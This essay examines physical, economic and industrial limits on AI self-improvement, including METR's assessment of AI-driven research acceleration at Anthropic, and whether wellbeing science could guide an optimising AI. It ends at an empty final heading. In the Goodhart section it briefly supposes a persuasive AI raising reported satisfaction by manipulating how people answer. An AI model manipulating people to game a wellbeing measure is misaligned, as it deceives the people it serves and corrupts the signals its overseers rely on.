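Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a rough research note from Forethought, use Landauer's limit on the energy needed to erase a bit to calculate a limit on the efficiency of AI chips. A typical operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it loses 8 bits. They add a little for intermediate steps and round up to 10 erasures per operation, which allows 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. They estimate that chips in early 2025 performed about 10¹³ operations per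 joule, which is lower than the limit by a factor of about three million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

Their figure for existing chips is slightly high. Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a unit of computing power, performs at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second and draws 700 watts, or about 3 × 10¹² operations per joule. Its successor, the B200, performs about 4.5 × 10¹² per joule, and approaches 10¹³ only with 4-bit numbers. For 8-bit work, the gap to the limit is therefore closer to seven orders of magnitude.

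The figure of ten erasures is more doubtful. An ordinary circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers contains hundreds of logic gates, and most of them discard information. Ten erasures would be enough only for a circuit that kept nearly all its intermediate results and then undid the steps that produced them. If engineers never build such circuits, the ceiling could be ten or a hundred times lower. If they build fully reversible computers, it could be higher, because Landauer's limit applies only to erasure and these computers would erase almost nothing. Davidson and colleagues also cite an estimate by Epoch AI that present chip technology has room for only a 200-fold improvement, so most of the improvement needed to reach the ceiling depends on technology that does not yet exist.

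Human brains are also far from Landauer's limit. Davidson and colleagues assume that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. Spread over 30 years, that is about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A brain uses about 20 watts, so it would perform about 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. That would make it several times as efficient as a modern chip, but still about 600,000 times less efficient than the limit allows.

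### Software, sunlight and guesswork

Chips are only one part of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. The table shows how much further Davidson and colleagues think each part could grow.

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 13 (range 9 to 17) | A comparison with human learning, plus a guess at how far the brain is from ideal |
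| Chip efficiency | About 6 | Landauer's limit and ten erasures per operation |
| Chip production on Earth | 5 | AI's share of electricity rising 100-fold and energy supply 3,000-fold |
| Chip production in space | 9 more | Capturing all the Sun's output |

Together these come to about 33 orders of magnitude. Only the figures for chip efficiency and sunlight rest mainly on physics.

For software, Davidson and colleagues assumed that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with 10²⁹ operations, five orders of magnitude more than a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. They then added 4 to 12 orders for better data than people learn from and better algorithms than the brain's. The 10²⁹ now looks too high. Epoch AI reports that the record for the largest AI data centre was 80,000 H100 equivalents in August 2024 and has doubled every seven months since, which implies about a million by autumn 2026. If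 each performs 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second and is busy 40 per cent of the time, a site of that size would need about eight years for 10²⁹ operations. OpenAI has already released GPT-6, so its training almost certainly used far fewer. If it used 10²⁸, the gap to human learning would be four orders instead of five, and the midpoint of the total estimate would be 12 orders instead of 13.

That correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the other step, where 4 and 12 orders of magnitude differ by a factor of a hundred million. Some estimates of this kind rely on Chinchilla scaling, a rule for dividing a fixed amount of computing between a larger network and more training data. At its extreme, the rule implies that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. James Tillman, a researcher at Forethought, doubts an estimate based on this in Forethought's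 *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). Researchers derived the rule from networks and data sets of ordinary proportions, so it is weak evidence about such an extreme case.

These levels of energy use are possible in principle but would transform the planet. AI chips used an estimated 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity when Davidson and colleagues wrote, so a hundredfold rise would take them to 10 to 30 per cent. The world uses energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. Three thousand times that is 6 × 10¹⁶ watts, roughly a third of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

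Even this much computing would achieve little on some tasks. The hardware rows of the table add up to an increase of 20 orders of magnitude. The running time of the GW method for calculating band gaps grows as the fourth power of the number of electrons, so this increase would extend a calculation from 100 electrons to 10 million, far fewer than the roughly 10²⁰ in a grain of sand.

### Chips, power and construction in 2026

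The supply of computing power is growing quickly by the standards of heavy industry, but slowly compared with software, which a computer can copy in minutes. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect only a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

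The total stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Raw computing power understates what the newest chips can do. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, Li (2026) reports that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold over a year in which raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

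The supply of computing power sometimes rises sharply. Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU compute shipments doubled from Q2 to Q3 2026*, found that the chip company Broadcom doubled the computing power it shipped from one quarter to the next, to the equivalent of two million H100s. It sold about 65 per cent more chips, and the chips were more powerful. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that demand still exceeds supply. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

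Data centres have kept pace with the chips so far. The Colossus 1 site in Tennessee doubled in five and a half months, from 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024 to 200,000 in February 2025. The record for electrical power at a single site has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Computing power at the record sites doubles every seven months and electrical power every ten, so computing per watt there must be growing about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, present chip technology would use up its remaining 200-fold improvement in about 15 years, and reaching Landauer's limit would take more than 40. These figures are extrapolated from two years of records at a few sites, and AI may speed up chip design. Still, they suggest that for the next decade the rate of building will constrain AI much more than the physics of computation will.

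No single AI developer can use the world's whole supply of computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of global AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. A large developer can ease this limit for a time by spending more. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

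### Can research labour replace computing power?

An AI that could improve itself through software alone would not have to wait for more chips. But AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. The question is how much a company could gain from a vast number of AI researchers if the computing power for their experiments stayed the same.

Economists describe the problem with a production function, a formula for the output that given inputs produce. The usual choice in this debate has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

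F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

K is the computing power available for experiments, L is human or AI research labour, and F is the effective research effort they produce together. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of computing relative to labour, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. Economists often give the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ. If σ is 2 and labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing, a company that minimises its costs will use about 2 per cent more computing per worker.

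Suppose that computing and labour have equal weights and both start at 1, so that F is also 1. Now keep computing fixed and let labour grow without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, and F approaches

(1/2)^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ).

This value is 2 when ρ is −1 and 2⁵, or 32, when ρ is −0.2. The table shows how research effort rises toward it.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
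|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

With ρ at −1, a company could at most double its research effort, however much labour it added. With ρ at −0.2, the limit is a 32-fold increase, which would be enough to do a decade's research in under four months. The rows differ much less at ten times the labour than at a thousand times, so a moderate speed-up today gives little information about which row is right.

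Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies responded by buying much more computing per employee. This suggests that computing can replace labour, and therefore that labour can replace computing. Their estimate of σ was 2.58, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6 and implies no ceiling.

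They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. Those models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as each unit of computing became cheaper. Using the number of these experiments instead of raw computing, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

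The data are not sufficient to show which of the two versions is correct. They consist of 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for how OpenAI split its computing between research and training in 2024, but had to assume that the same ratio held for every company in every year. They also took some wages from job advertisements. If the true ratio changed much over the decade, the estimate based on large experiments could be badly wrong.

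The history of the field gives some support to the pessimistic version. Forethought points out that transformers and mixture of experts, a technique that uses only part of a network at a time, are beneficial only at large scale. Automated researchers restricted to small experiments might have tested both and rejected them. But an AI might be much better than people at using small experiments to predict the results of large ones. If it could learn as much from experiments a thousandth of the size, it could run a thousand times as many on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu assume in their estimates that this skill stays constant.

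Whitfill and Wu also show how an intelligence explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the extra AI labour from better software can keep accelerating progress, as long as new ideas do not become harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling. An explosion would then require each improvement to make the next so much easier that even a fixed team of human researchers would eventually produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

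Later theoretical work has refined the question more than it has answered it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour and the computing used for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training as four separate bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour replaces human labour, but explicitly leaves out the possibility that a shortage of experiments holds both back.

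### McGrew and Naam on diminishing returns

Bob McGrew, who used to direct research at OpenAI and now runs the industrial start-up Arda, believes that chips are the main constraint. InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026) summarises his interview on the podcast No Priors. McGrew rejects the popular argument that automating 50, 90 or 99 per cent of AI research would make it 2, 10 or 100 times as fast. The argument applies Amdahl's law with human labour as the only slow component. McGrew says that even in 2024 the number of graphics chips, their location and the networks between them held OpenAI's research back more than the number of staff did.

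McGrew estimates that companies now get about 35 per cent of the discoveries they could get from their chips. Full automation might raise this to 90 per cent, a single leap comparable to the one from GPT-4o to reasoning models such as o3. After that, progress would again depend on the supply of chips. The gain would be a factor of about 2.6. In the CES formula with equal weights, that ceiling corresponds to a ρ of about −0.7, between the top two rows of the table. McGrew's percentages are an experienced manager's judgement, though, and depend on knowing the best possible use of a chip. A superintelligence might find much better uses than he has in mind.

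In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from OpenAI's published figures. The company's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. If that relation held, ten times the tokens would bring only about 25 per cent more experiments, as one would expect if chips were scarce. But counting experiments misses any improvement in their quality, and the leading models already choose experiments more efficiently than human experts do.

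Naam tentatively estimates that the feedback from AI into better AI is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. He thinks running more copies would not help much, because large teams of agents solve many problems faster but make only small gains on harder ones. He bases this on tests of current systems and expects to revise it as new evidence arrives.

### METR's review of Anthropic

New evidence came within three weeks from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an attempt to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing and staff.

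Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps 80 per cent, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

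The estimate depends heavily on how the scores are analysed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other reasonable methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI is strongest. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that readers cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers.

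Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much faster researchers must have become to double the pace of progress. Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better methods, so if only the methods improve faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. With equal weights on the two and ρ at 0, output grows as the square root of labour, so this requires four to nine times the labour (2² to 3²). Cotra raises the figure to about ten because the easy ideas run out sooner, and notes that Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve.

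These numbers would count against a ρ of −1, under which labour alone can at most double research effort. But the computing power used for experiments may have grown too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became much faster would have a strong incentive to buy them more computing power. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. Ten times the labour alone raises the pace 3.5-fold, while ten times both raises it tenfold. After allowing for additional research computing, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

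METR is confident that faster growth in computing for training does not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli is talking about computing for experiments. His explanation requires that computing for experiments grew faster after October 2025 than before. Epoch AI's estimates of Anthropic's spending are not enough to confirm this, because they combine research, training and serving customers. If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic sped up partly because it could buy more chips, which is closer to McGrew's account than to an explosion driven by software alone.

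### The slowest step in a feedback loop

Even without a limit on research effort, each round of self-improvement takes time. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this the generation time and argues that it determines how explosive the process can be.

Solomonoff gave a simple model of an intelligence explosion in 1985. Suppose researchers that are themselves AIs need two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. The total time, 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, approaches four years, at which point computer speed in the model would become infinite.

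Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because a factory has to make the new chips. The first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one takes three months. After four years, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. From then on, their speed grows 16-fold every year but remains finite. Ord proves that a minimum generation time always rules out infinite growth in a finite time, however large each improvement is.

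Ord suggests that one cycle of improvement takes seconds when improving the software around a finished model, months when designing a better way to train one, and decades when replacing the machines that print the finest chips. The faster cycles probably run out of possible improvements unless slower ones supply something new. Ord expects growth to speed up as AI takes over the work, continue for a while at a fast but steady exponential rate, and then level off. It might level off well below any physical limit, for example because the training data or the basic design of neural networks allows no further gains.

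A minimum generation time may therefore still allow very fast progress. Ord notes that if AI simply made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate the likely size of an explosion driven only by software. They guess that there is about a 60 per cent chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. These judgements are based on a model with very uncertain inputs, including the distance to the software ceiling that Tillman doubts.

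### Machines that build machines

A shortage of chips and power stations limits an AI only until someone builds more of them, and eventually machines might do the building. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages of this growth in industry. At first, AI directs human workers, which they argue could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and a fully automated industry using today's physical technology might double in size about once a year. Much later, with molecular-scale machines, it might double in days or weeks.

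Repeated doubling reaches even a very high limit quickly. An industry that doubled its energy supply every year would need about 12 years to reach the 3,000-fold increase that Davidson and colleagues consider possible on Earth. The further billionfold increase from capturing the Sun's whole output would take another 30 years. If the doubling time fell to a month, both increases would take three and a half years in total. Exponential growth has to end beyond the solar system, because nothing travels faster than light and the volume of space within reach can therefore grow only as the cube of time.

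Some bacteria divide every 20 minutes, so physical systems can copy themselves quickly. But bacteria take in simple nutrients and make nearly everything else they need. A robot factory needs steel, motors, chips and thousands of other products, and a shortage of any one of them can delay the building of new factories. Suppose robots can make every part of a new factory except one kind of bearing, and the outside supply of that bearing grows by 10 per cent a year. Once the spare bearings run out, the number of factories can grow by only 10 per cent a year, however quickly the robots work.

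Today's factories are far from being able to copy themselves. McGrew says that a conventional automated line takes about half a year to build and becomes useless when the shape of the part changes, whereas a human worker can learn a new task in a day. McGrew's company hopes to cut the changeover time for an automated line to seven days by using AI to control robot arms with cameras. Here too, intelligence would shorten a physical step without eliminating it.

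McGrew still expects factories that design and build other factories to follow, so he disagrees with Davidson and Hadshar more about timing than possibility. He points out that even an AI able to design a sphere of solar collectors around the Sun would have to start with existing machinery. It would need bulldozers to clear the site for a data centre, and also to clear the site for a bulldozer factory. People would have to build most of the first generation with today's equipment and at roughly today's speed.

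## Whether the science of wellbeing can guide optimisation

An AI with bulldozers, factories and plenty of power would still have to decide what to build. If it wanted to make people's lives as good as possible, it would need to define wellbeing, measure it and know what causes it. An AI that wanted to harm people would not need a theory of wellbeing. Sceptics who doubt that intelligence would be enough usually point out that wellbeing is measured by proxies and that its causes are poorly understood. Its definition is also uncertain, because philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well.

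### Three theories of a good life

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person living it gets what they want. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and health, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

These theories usually imply the same choice. Curing a painful illness, for example, reduces suffering, gives patients what they want and restores their health. The theories conflict more often when an agent has unusual powers. Suppose an AI could give a composer one of three futures. In the first, she finishes the symphony she wants above all to write, but the work makes her miserable and drives away her friends. In the second, a drug makes her blissfully content to watch television for the rest of her life. In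 the third, she gives up music for good health, close friends and wide learning, which she wants less than the symphony and enjoys less than the drug.

Hedonism favours the drug, and desire theory favours the symphony. A list of friendship, knowledge and health favours the life without music, but one that gives achievement enough weight might favour the symphony. Desire theorists also have to decide which desires count, because after taking the drug the composer may want nothing but television.

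Researchers could measure a person's pleasure in each possible future perfectly and still disagree about which future is best. A superintelligence might find philosophical arguments that people have missed, but it could not test its answer by experiment.

The philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova doubts that one theory of wellbeing fits every context. On this view, a social worker assessing a toddler and a doctor advising a dying patient may rightly use different ideas of wellbeing. In *Positive AI*, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024) similarly think that the right theory for designing an AI product may vary with the setting. They ask, for example, how a designer should weigh autonomy against social connection on a discussion site such as Reddit. Using several theories works well for AI systems with narrow jobs. But an AI that divided a budget between the toddler and the patient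 would have to compare their gains, and two separate theories provide no common scale.

### What survey answers can measure

Most research on wellbeing relies on questions such as how satisfied people are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. An answer of 8 means more satisfied than 7, but the answers do not show whether the step from 7 to 8 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* that this limitation undermines comparisons of average happiness.

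Suppose that people in two towns describe themselves as "not too happy", "pretty happy" or "very happy", and that researchers label these answers 1, 2 and 3. In Ashby, everyone answers "pretty happy", so the average is 2. In Barton, 60 per cent answer "not too happy" and 40 per cent answer "very happy", so the average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8, and Ashby seems happier. But if the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy" is twice as large as the step below it, the labels should be 1, 2 and 4. Barton's average is then 2.2 while Ashby's is still 2, so Barton seems happier. The answers fit both sets of labels equally well.

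Relabelling could not reverse the ranking if, for every level, Ashby had more people than Barton at or above it. Even then, people who give the same answer may differ in how happy they are, which could change the true averages. Bond and Lang conclude that the conditions for ranking two groups without further assumptions are "unlikely to ever be satisfied". None of the nine prominent areas of happiness research they tested met the conditions. An earlier version of *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* lists the areas, which include comparisons between countries and the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness.

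One response is to compare medians instead of averages. *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) points out that relabelling never changes which group has the higher median. The median resident is "pretty happy" in Ashby and "not too happy" in Barton under any labels that keep the order. But the median is a poor target for an optimiser, because an AI could make the least happy 40 per cent of a town much more miserable without changing the median.

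*The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) defends numerical ratings of feelings by showing that they predict what people do. It uses surveys that had followed about 700,000 people in Britain, Germany and Australia, some for decades. People who reported low satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health were more likely to move house, separate, change jobs or go to hospital in the following year. In 9 of 12 comparisons, one satisfaction score predicted these events better than a set of social and economic facts, including income, education and marital status. The margin was often tiny. For moving house in Germany, the score accounted for 9.1 per cent of the variation and the other facts for 8.9 per cent.

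The chance of leaving also fell by roughly the same amount with each extra point of satisfaction, so people are clearly not choosing numbers at random. The steady fall suggests that they space their answers fairly evenly, but it does not prove this, because nobody knows whether the chance of leaving changes evenly with the feeling itself.

Kaiser and Lepinteur ran a more direct test in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025, revised June 2026). They asked 1,127 people in Britain and America to move sliders along a line to show how they had interpreted the gaps between the answers from 0 to 10. They scored the results from 0, for equal gaps, to 1, for a single gap that covers the whole scale. The average score was between 0.15 and 0.20, and about 36 per cent of people said they had meant the gaps to be equal. The ranking of Ashby and Barton reverses once the upper gap is more than 1.5 times the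 lower one. That ratio scores 0.20 on this measure, so the reversal is just about plausible.

Kaiser and Lepinteur then recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. Some relabelling could reverse the sign of about 60 per cent of them, but only 25 per cent if the gaps between points on the scale were no more uneven than in people's typical use of it. The papers' statistically significant main findings almost never reversed under such plausible relabelling.

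The relative sizes of effects were much less reliable. Suppose that losing a job moves people from 5 to 3 and a pay rise moves them from 7 to 8. If all steps are equal, the job loss matters twice as much as the pay rise. If the lower steps are twice as large as the upper ones, it matters four times as much. A government can rely on the surveys to learn whether unemployment is bad, but an AI dividing money between creating jobs and raising pay needs the ratio of the two effects, which Kaiser and Lepinteur found that plausible relabelling can change substantially.

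### Choosing by a flawed score

The harm a poor measure does depends on the kind of error it contains. Suppose an AI can choose among 1,000 policies whose true effects on wellbeing follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With a perfect measure, it would pick the best policy, whose expected value is 3.24.

Now suppose that the AI sees only a score, equal to the true value plus an independent random error with the same variance. The scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, so the highest of them averages 3.24 × √2 = 4.58. Since true value and error contribute equally to the variation, on average half of a high score is error. The chosen policy therefore has an expected true value of 2.29. More generally, if scores and true values follow bell curves and have a correlation of r,

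expected true value of the chosen policy = r × 3.24.

In this example r is 1/√2, or 0.71, so the AI loses 29 per cent of the possible gain. It can recover the loss by considering more policies. The best of a million has an expected value of 4.86 with a perfect measure and 3.44 with the noisy one, which is more than a perfect measure achieves with a thousand. This result depends on the bell curves. If a few errors are enormous, the highest scores may consist almost entirely of error.

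Systematic error can be much worse. Many online services choose what to show people by how long it holds their attention. Suppose content that holds attention longer tends to be slightly worse for people, with a correlation of −0.3. The item that holds attention longest out of 1,000 then has an expected true value of −0.3 × 3.24 = −0.97. Searching a million items lowers this to −1.46, so the AI does more harm the more items it searches.

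Some evidence suggests that attention is this kind of measure. According to QOSHE's *World Report* (2026), an article on this year's World Happiness Report, life satisfaction is highest among people who use social media little. This may partly be because unhappy people use it more. But American college students say they use social media because others do and wish it did not exist, so their heavy use is poor evidence that it makes their lives better.

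Goodhart's law also implies that a good measure of wellbeing can become a bad one when an AI starts to optimise it. Most of today's policies can raise reported satisfaction only by improving people's lives or at least how they feel. An AI as persuasive as those Hackenburg and colleagues tested might instead raise it by convincing people that a 9 means that nothing terrible has happened lately. As with the blood marker for ageing, past data would not show that this could happen.

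### What makes people happier

An AI with a sound measure of wellbeing would still have to know what raises it. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, psychologists at the University of British Columbia, reviewed the evidence for the five strategies for happiness that news media recommend most: gratitude, socialising, exercise, mindfulness or meditation, and time in nature. Scimex's *Media tips on being happy lack scientific evidence* reports that they found 532 studies, of which only 57 were large enough to detect the expected benefits or had been preregistered. Researchers who preregister a study commit to a method of analysis before they see the data, which stops them from trying many analyses and publishing the one that gives the result they wanted.

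Almost 95 per cent of the experiments on nature, exercise and mindfulness were too small. An experiment with 30 people in each of two groups has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations, which would be a huge benefit from a daily walk. An experiment would need about 1,600 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

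Folk and Dunn showed that the evidence for the strategies is weak, not that the strategies fail. Some researchers think even this conclusion is too strong. Geoffrey Bird, a neuroscientist at Oxford, told the Science Media Centre that preregistration does not make a bad study good and that researchers can combine small studies to estimate an effect. Combining them reduces random error, but the estimate still leaves out failed studies that nobody published.

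Researchers have since run larger and more careful experiments. Preregistered studies have found surprisingly little evidence that random acts of kindness make people happier, but suggest that being more sociable may reliably help. They also provide strong evidence that giving money to disadvantaged people makes the recipients happier. *A multinational megastudy of the effects of gratitude practices on subjective well-being* (2026) compared six brief gratitude exercises with three control tasks among 10,696 people in 34 countries and found immediate effects. These effects do not show that people's lives will be better a year later.

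Specialists do agree on some points. *Global happiness researchers reveal keys to a good life* (Simon Fraser University, 2026) reports that, in a paper published in August 2026, many leading happiness researchers say the evidence has led them to spend more time with loved ones. One of them, the psychologist Lara Aknin, calls relationships "one of the most reliable predictors of happiness" (Laws, 2026, *Want to be happier?*). Relationships could predict happiness without causing it, since happy people may find it easier to make and keep friends. But the experiments on sociability support the view that company causes at least some of the happiness.

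Even a simple question, such as whether happiness keeps rising with income, can take a long time to settle. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that happiness rises with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levels off. In 2021 the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth found that it keeps rising well beyond $200,000. He had asked 33,391 employed Americans, through their phones, how they felt at various moments, and collected more than 1.7 million answers.

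Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, reanalysed the phone data and found both a plateau and a continued rise. Among the least happy 15 to 20 per cent, happiness rose with income up to $100,000 and then hardly at all. Among people in the middle it kept rising, and among the happiest 30 per cent it rose faster above $100,000 than below.

They traced the earlier disagreement partly to Kahneman and Deaton's questions, which asked for a yes or no about feelings such as enjoyment on the previous day. People with high incomes scored 89 per cent of the maximum for positive feelings, so the questions could hardly distinguish happy people from very happy ones. This error was systematic, so collecting 450,000 answers did not correct it. An AI that relied on those questions would have wrongly concluded that income above about $75,000 makes no difference to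 happiness.

Even the reconciled result may not show how money affects happiness. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions*, object that the analysis does not account for hidden common causes of income and happiness, such as good health. The least happy people earning $50,000 are also different people from the least happy earning $200,000. A pay rise might lift someone with debts out of the unhappiest group while doing little for someone in mourning, and the analysis cannot distinguish these cases.

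Income is only weakly associated with happiness in any case. The correlation was 0.09, which accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation between people. Median happiness differed by about five points out of 100 between people with household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. An AI aiming to raise happiness in a rich country would have to focus mostly on other factors, many of which also have small effects.

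### Populations that no scale can rank

Even if an AI solved all these problems and could measure exactly how well each life goes, it would still need a way to compare populations whenever its decisions affected who would exist. Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that no ranking of populations can satisfy all of our strong moral intuitions.

Simple rules for maximising wellbeing lead to disturbing choices. An AI that maximises total wellbeing will choose a vast population whose lives are barely worth living over a smaller one of very happy people. An AI that maximises average wellbeing can choose to add one tortured person rather than a million happy ones. Suppose 1,000 people each have a wellbeing of 100, where 0 marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Adding a million people at 90 lowers the average to about 90,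 but adding one tortured person at −900 lowers it only to 99.

Eckersley describes theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius showing that better formulas cannot remove every such problem. The table illustrates one of these theorems. Its numbers are examples, since the theorem requires only that suitable populations exist.

| Population | Wellbeing | Comparison with the row above |
|---|---|---|
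| P | 1,000 people at 100 | |
| Q | The same 1,000 at 101, and a million more at 1 | No worse, because everyone in P gains and the added lives are worth living |
| R | All 1,001,000 at 2 | At least as good, because it is equal and has a higher total |
| S | All 1,001,000 at 3 | Better, because everyone gains |

Each step looks reasonable, and together they imply that S is better than P. But many people also believe that some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population of people whose lives are barely worth living. If P is that very happy population, it is at least as good as S. S cannot be both better than P and no better than P, so anyone who ranks all four populations must give up one of these beliefs.

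Training an AI on human judgements does not avoid the contradiction. If people approve each step but also prefer P to S, a system that turns their answers into a single ranking has to overrule at least one of them. Eckersley proposes that an AI should instead treat some comparisons as uncertain. At least two would have to be uncertain, because if only the comparison between P and S were in doubt, the other three would still imply that S is better. When faced with an uncertain comparison, the AI could wait, look for another option or ask people to decide, though Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal.

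William MacAskill, who also worked on the estimates of AI's physical limits, has tried to improve the formula with a view he calls saturationism. On this view, extra lives add less and less value once many similar lives exist, so filling the universe with copies of the happiest mind is no longer best. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that this creates a new problem with suffering. If the badness of similar lives also levels off, a billion tortured lives could be as bad as a trillion, but if it doesn't, a tiny chance of immense suffering can outweigh everything else. It notes that MacAskill acknowledges the difficulty.

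These theorems apply to people as much as to machines, and greater intelligence cannot get around a contradiction. Most everyday decisions barely raise the issue, because they affect people who already exist. Eckersley points out that some public decisions raise it on a small scale, such as how a health service divides its money among longer lives, better lives and fertility treatment. An AI planning the settlement of other solar systems would face it on an enormous scale.

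### Relieving suffering without a complete theory

Defenders of a helpful superintelligence can reply that much suffering has known causes. Nobody needs to choose between hedonism and desire theory to see that a child with malaria would be better off without it. Hunger is bad for people however a survey is labelled, and preregistered experiments already support giving money to poor people.

A rough measure is also enough when options differ greatly. If one treatment relieves a hundred times as much pain per pound as another, an AI will still choose the better one even if its estimates of both are wrong by a factor of five in opposite directions. It will often choose wrongly between two treatments whose benefits differ by only 20 per cent, but that mistake does less harm.

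This reply refutes the claim that an AI could not improve lives at all. But it replaces the goal of maximising wellbeing with the goal of removing obvious harms, and some causes of misery are better known than their cures. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that heartbreak, bereavement and clinical depression may explain why the unhappiest people seem to gain little from incomes above $100,000. As an AI dealt with hunger and infectious disease, more of the remaining choices would involve such problems, or trade-offs between goods on which the theories differ.

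### What an AI could add to the science

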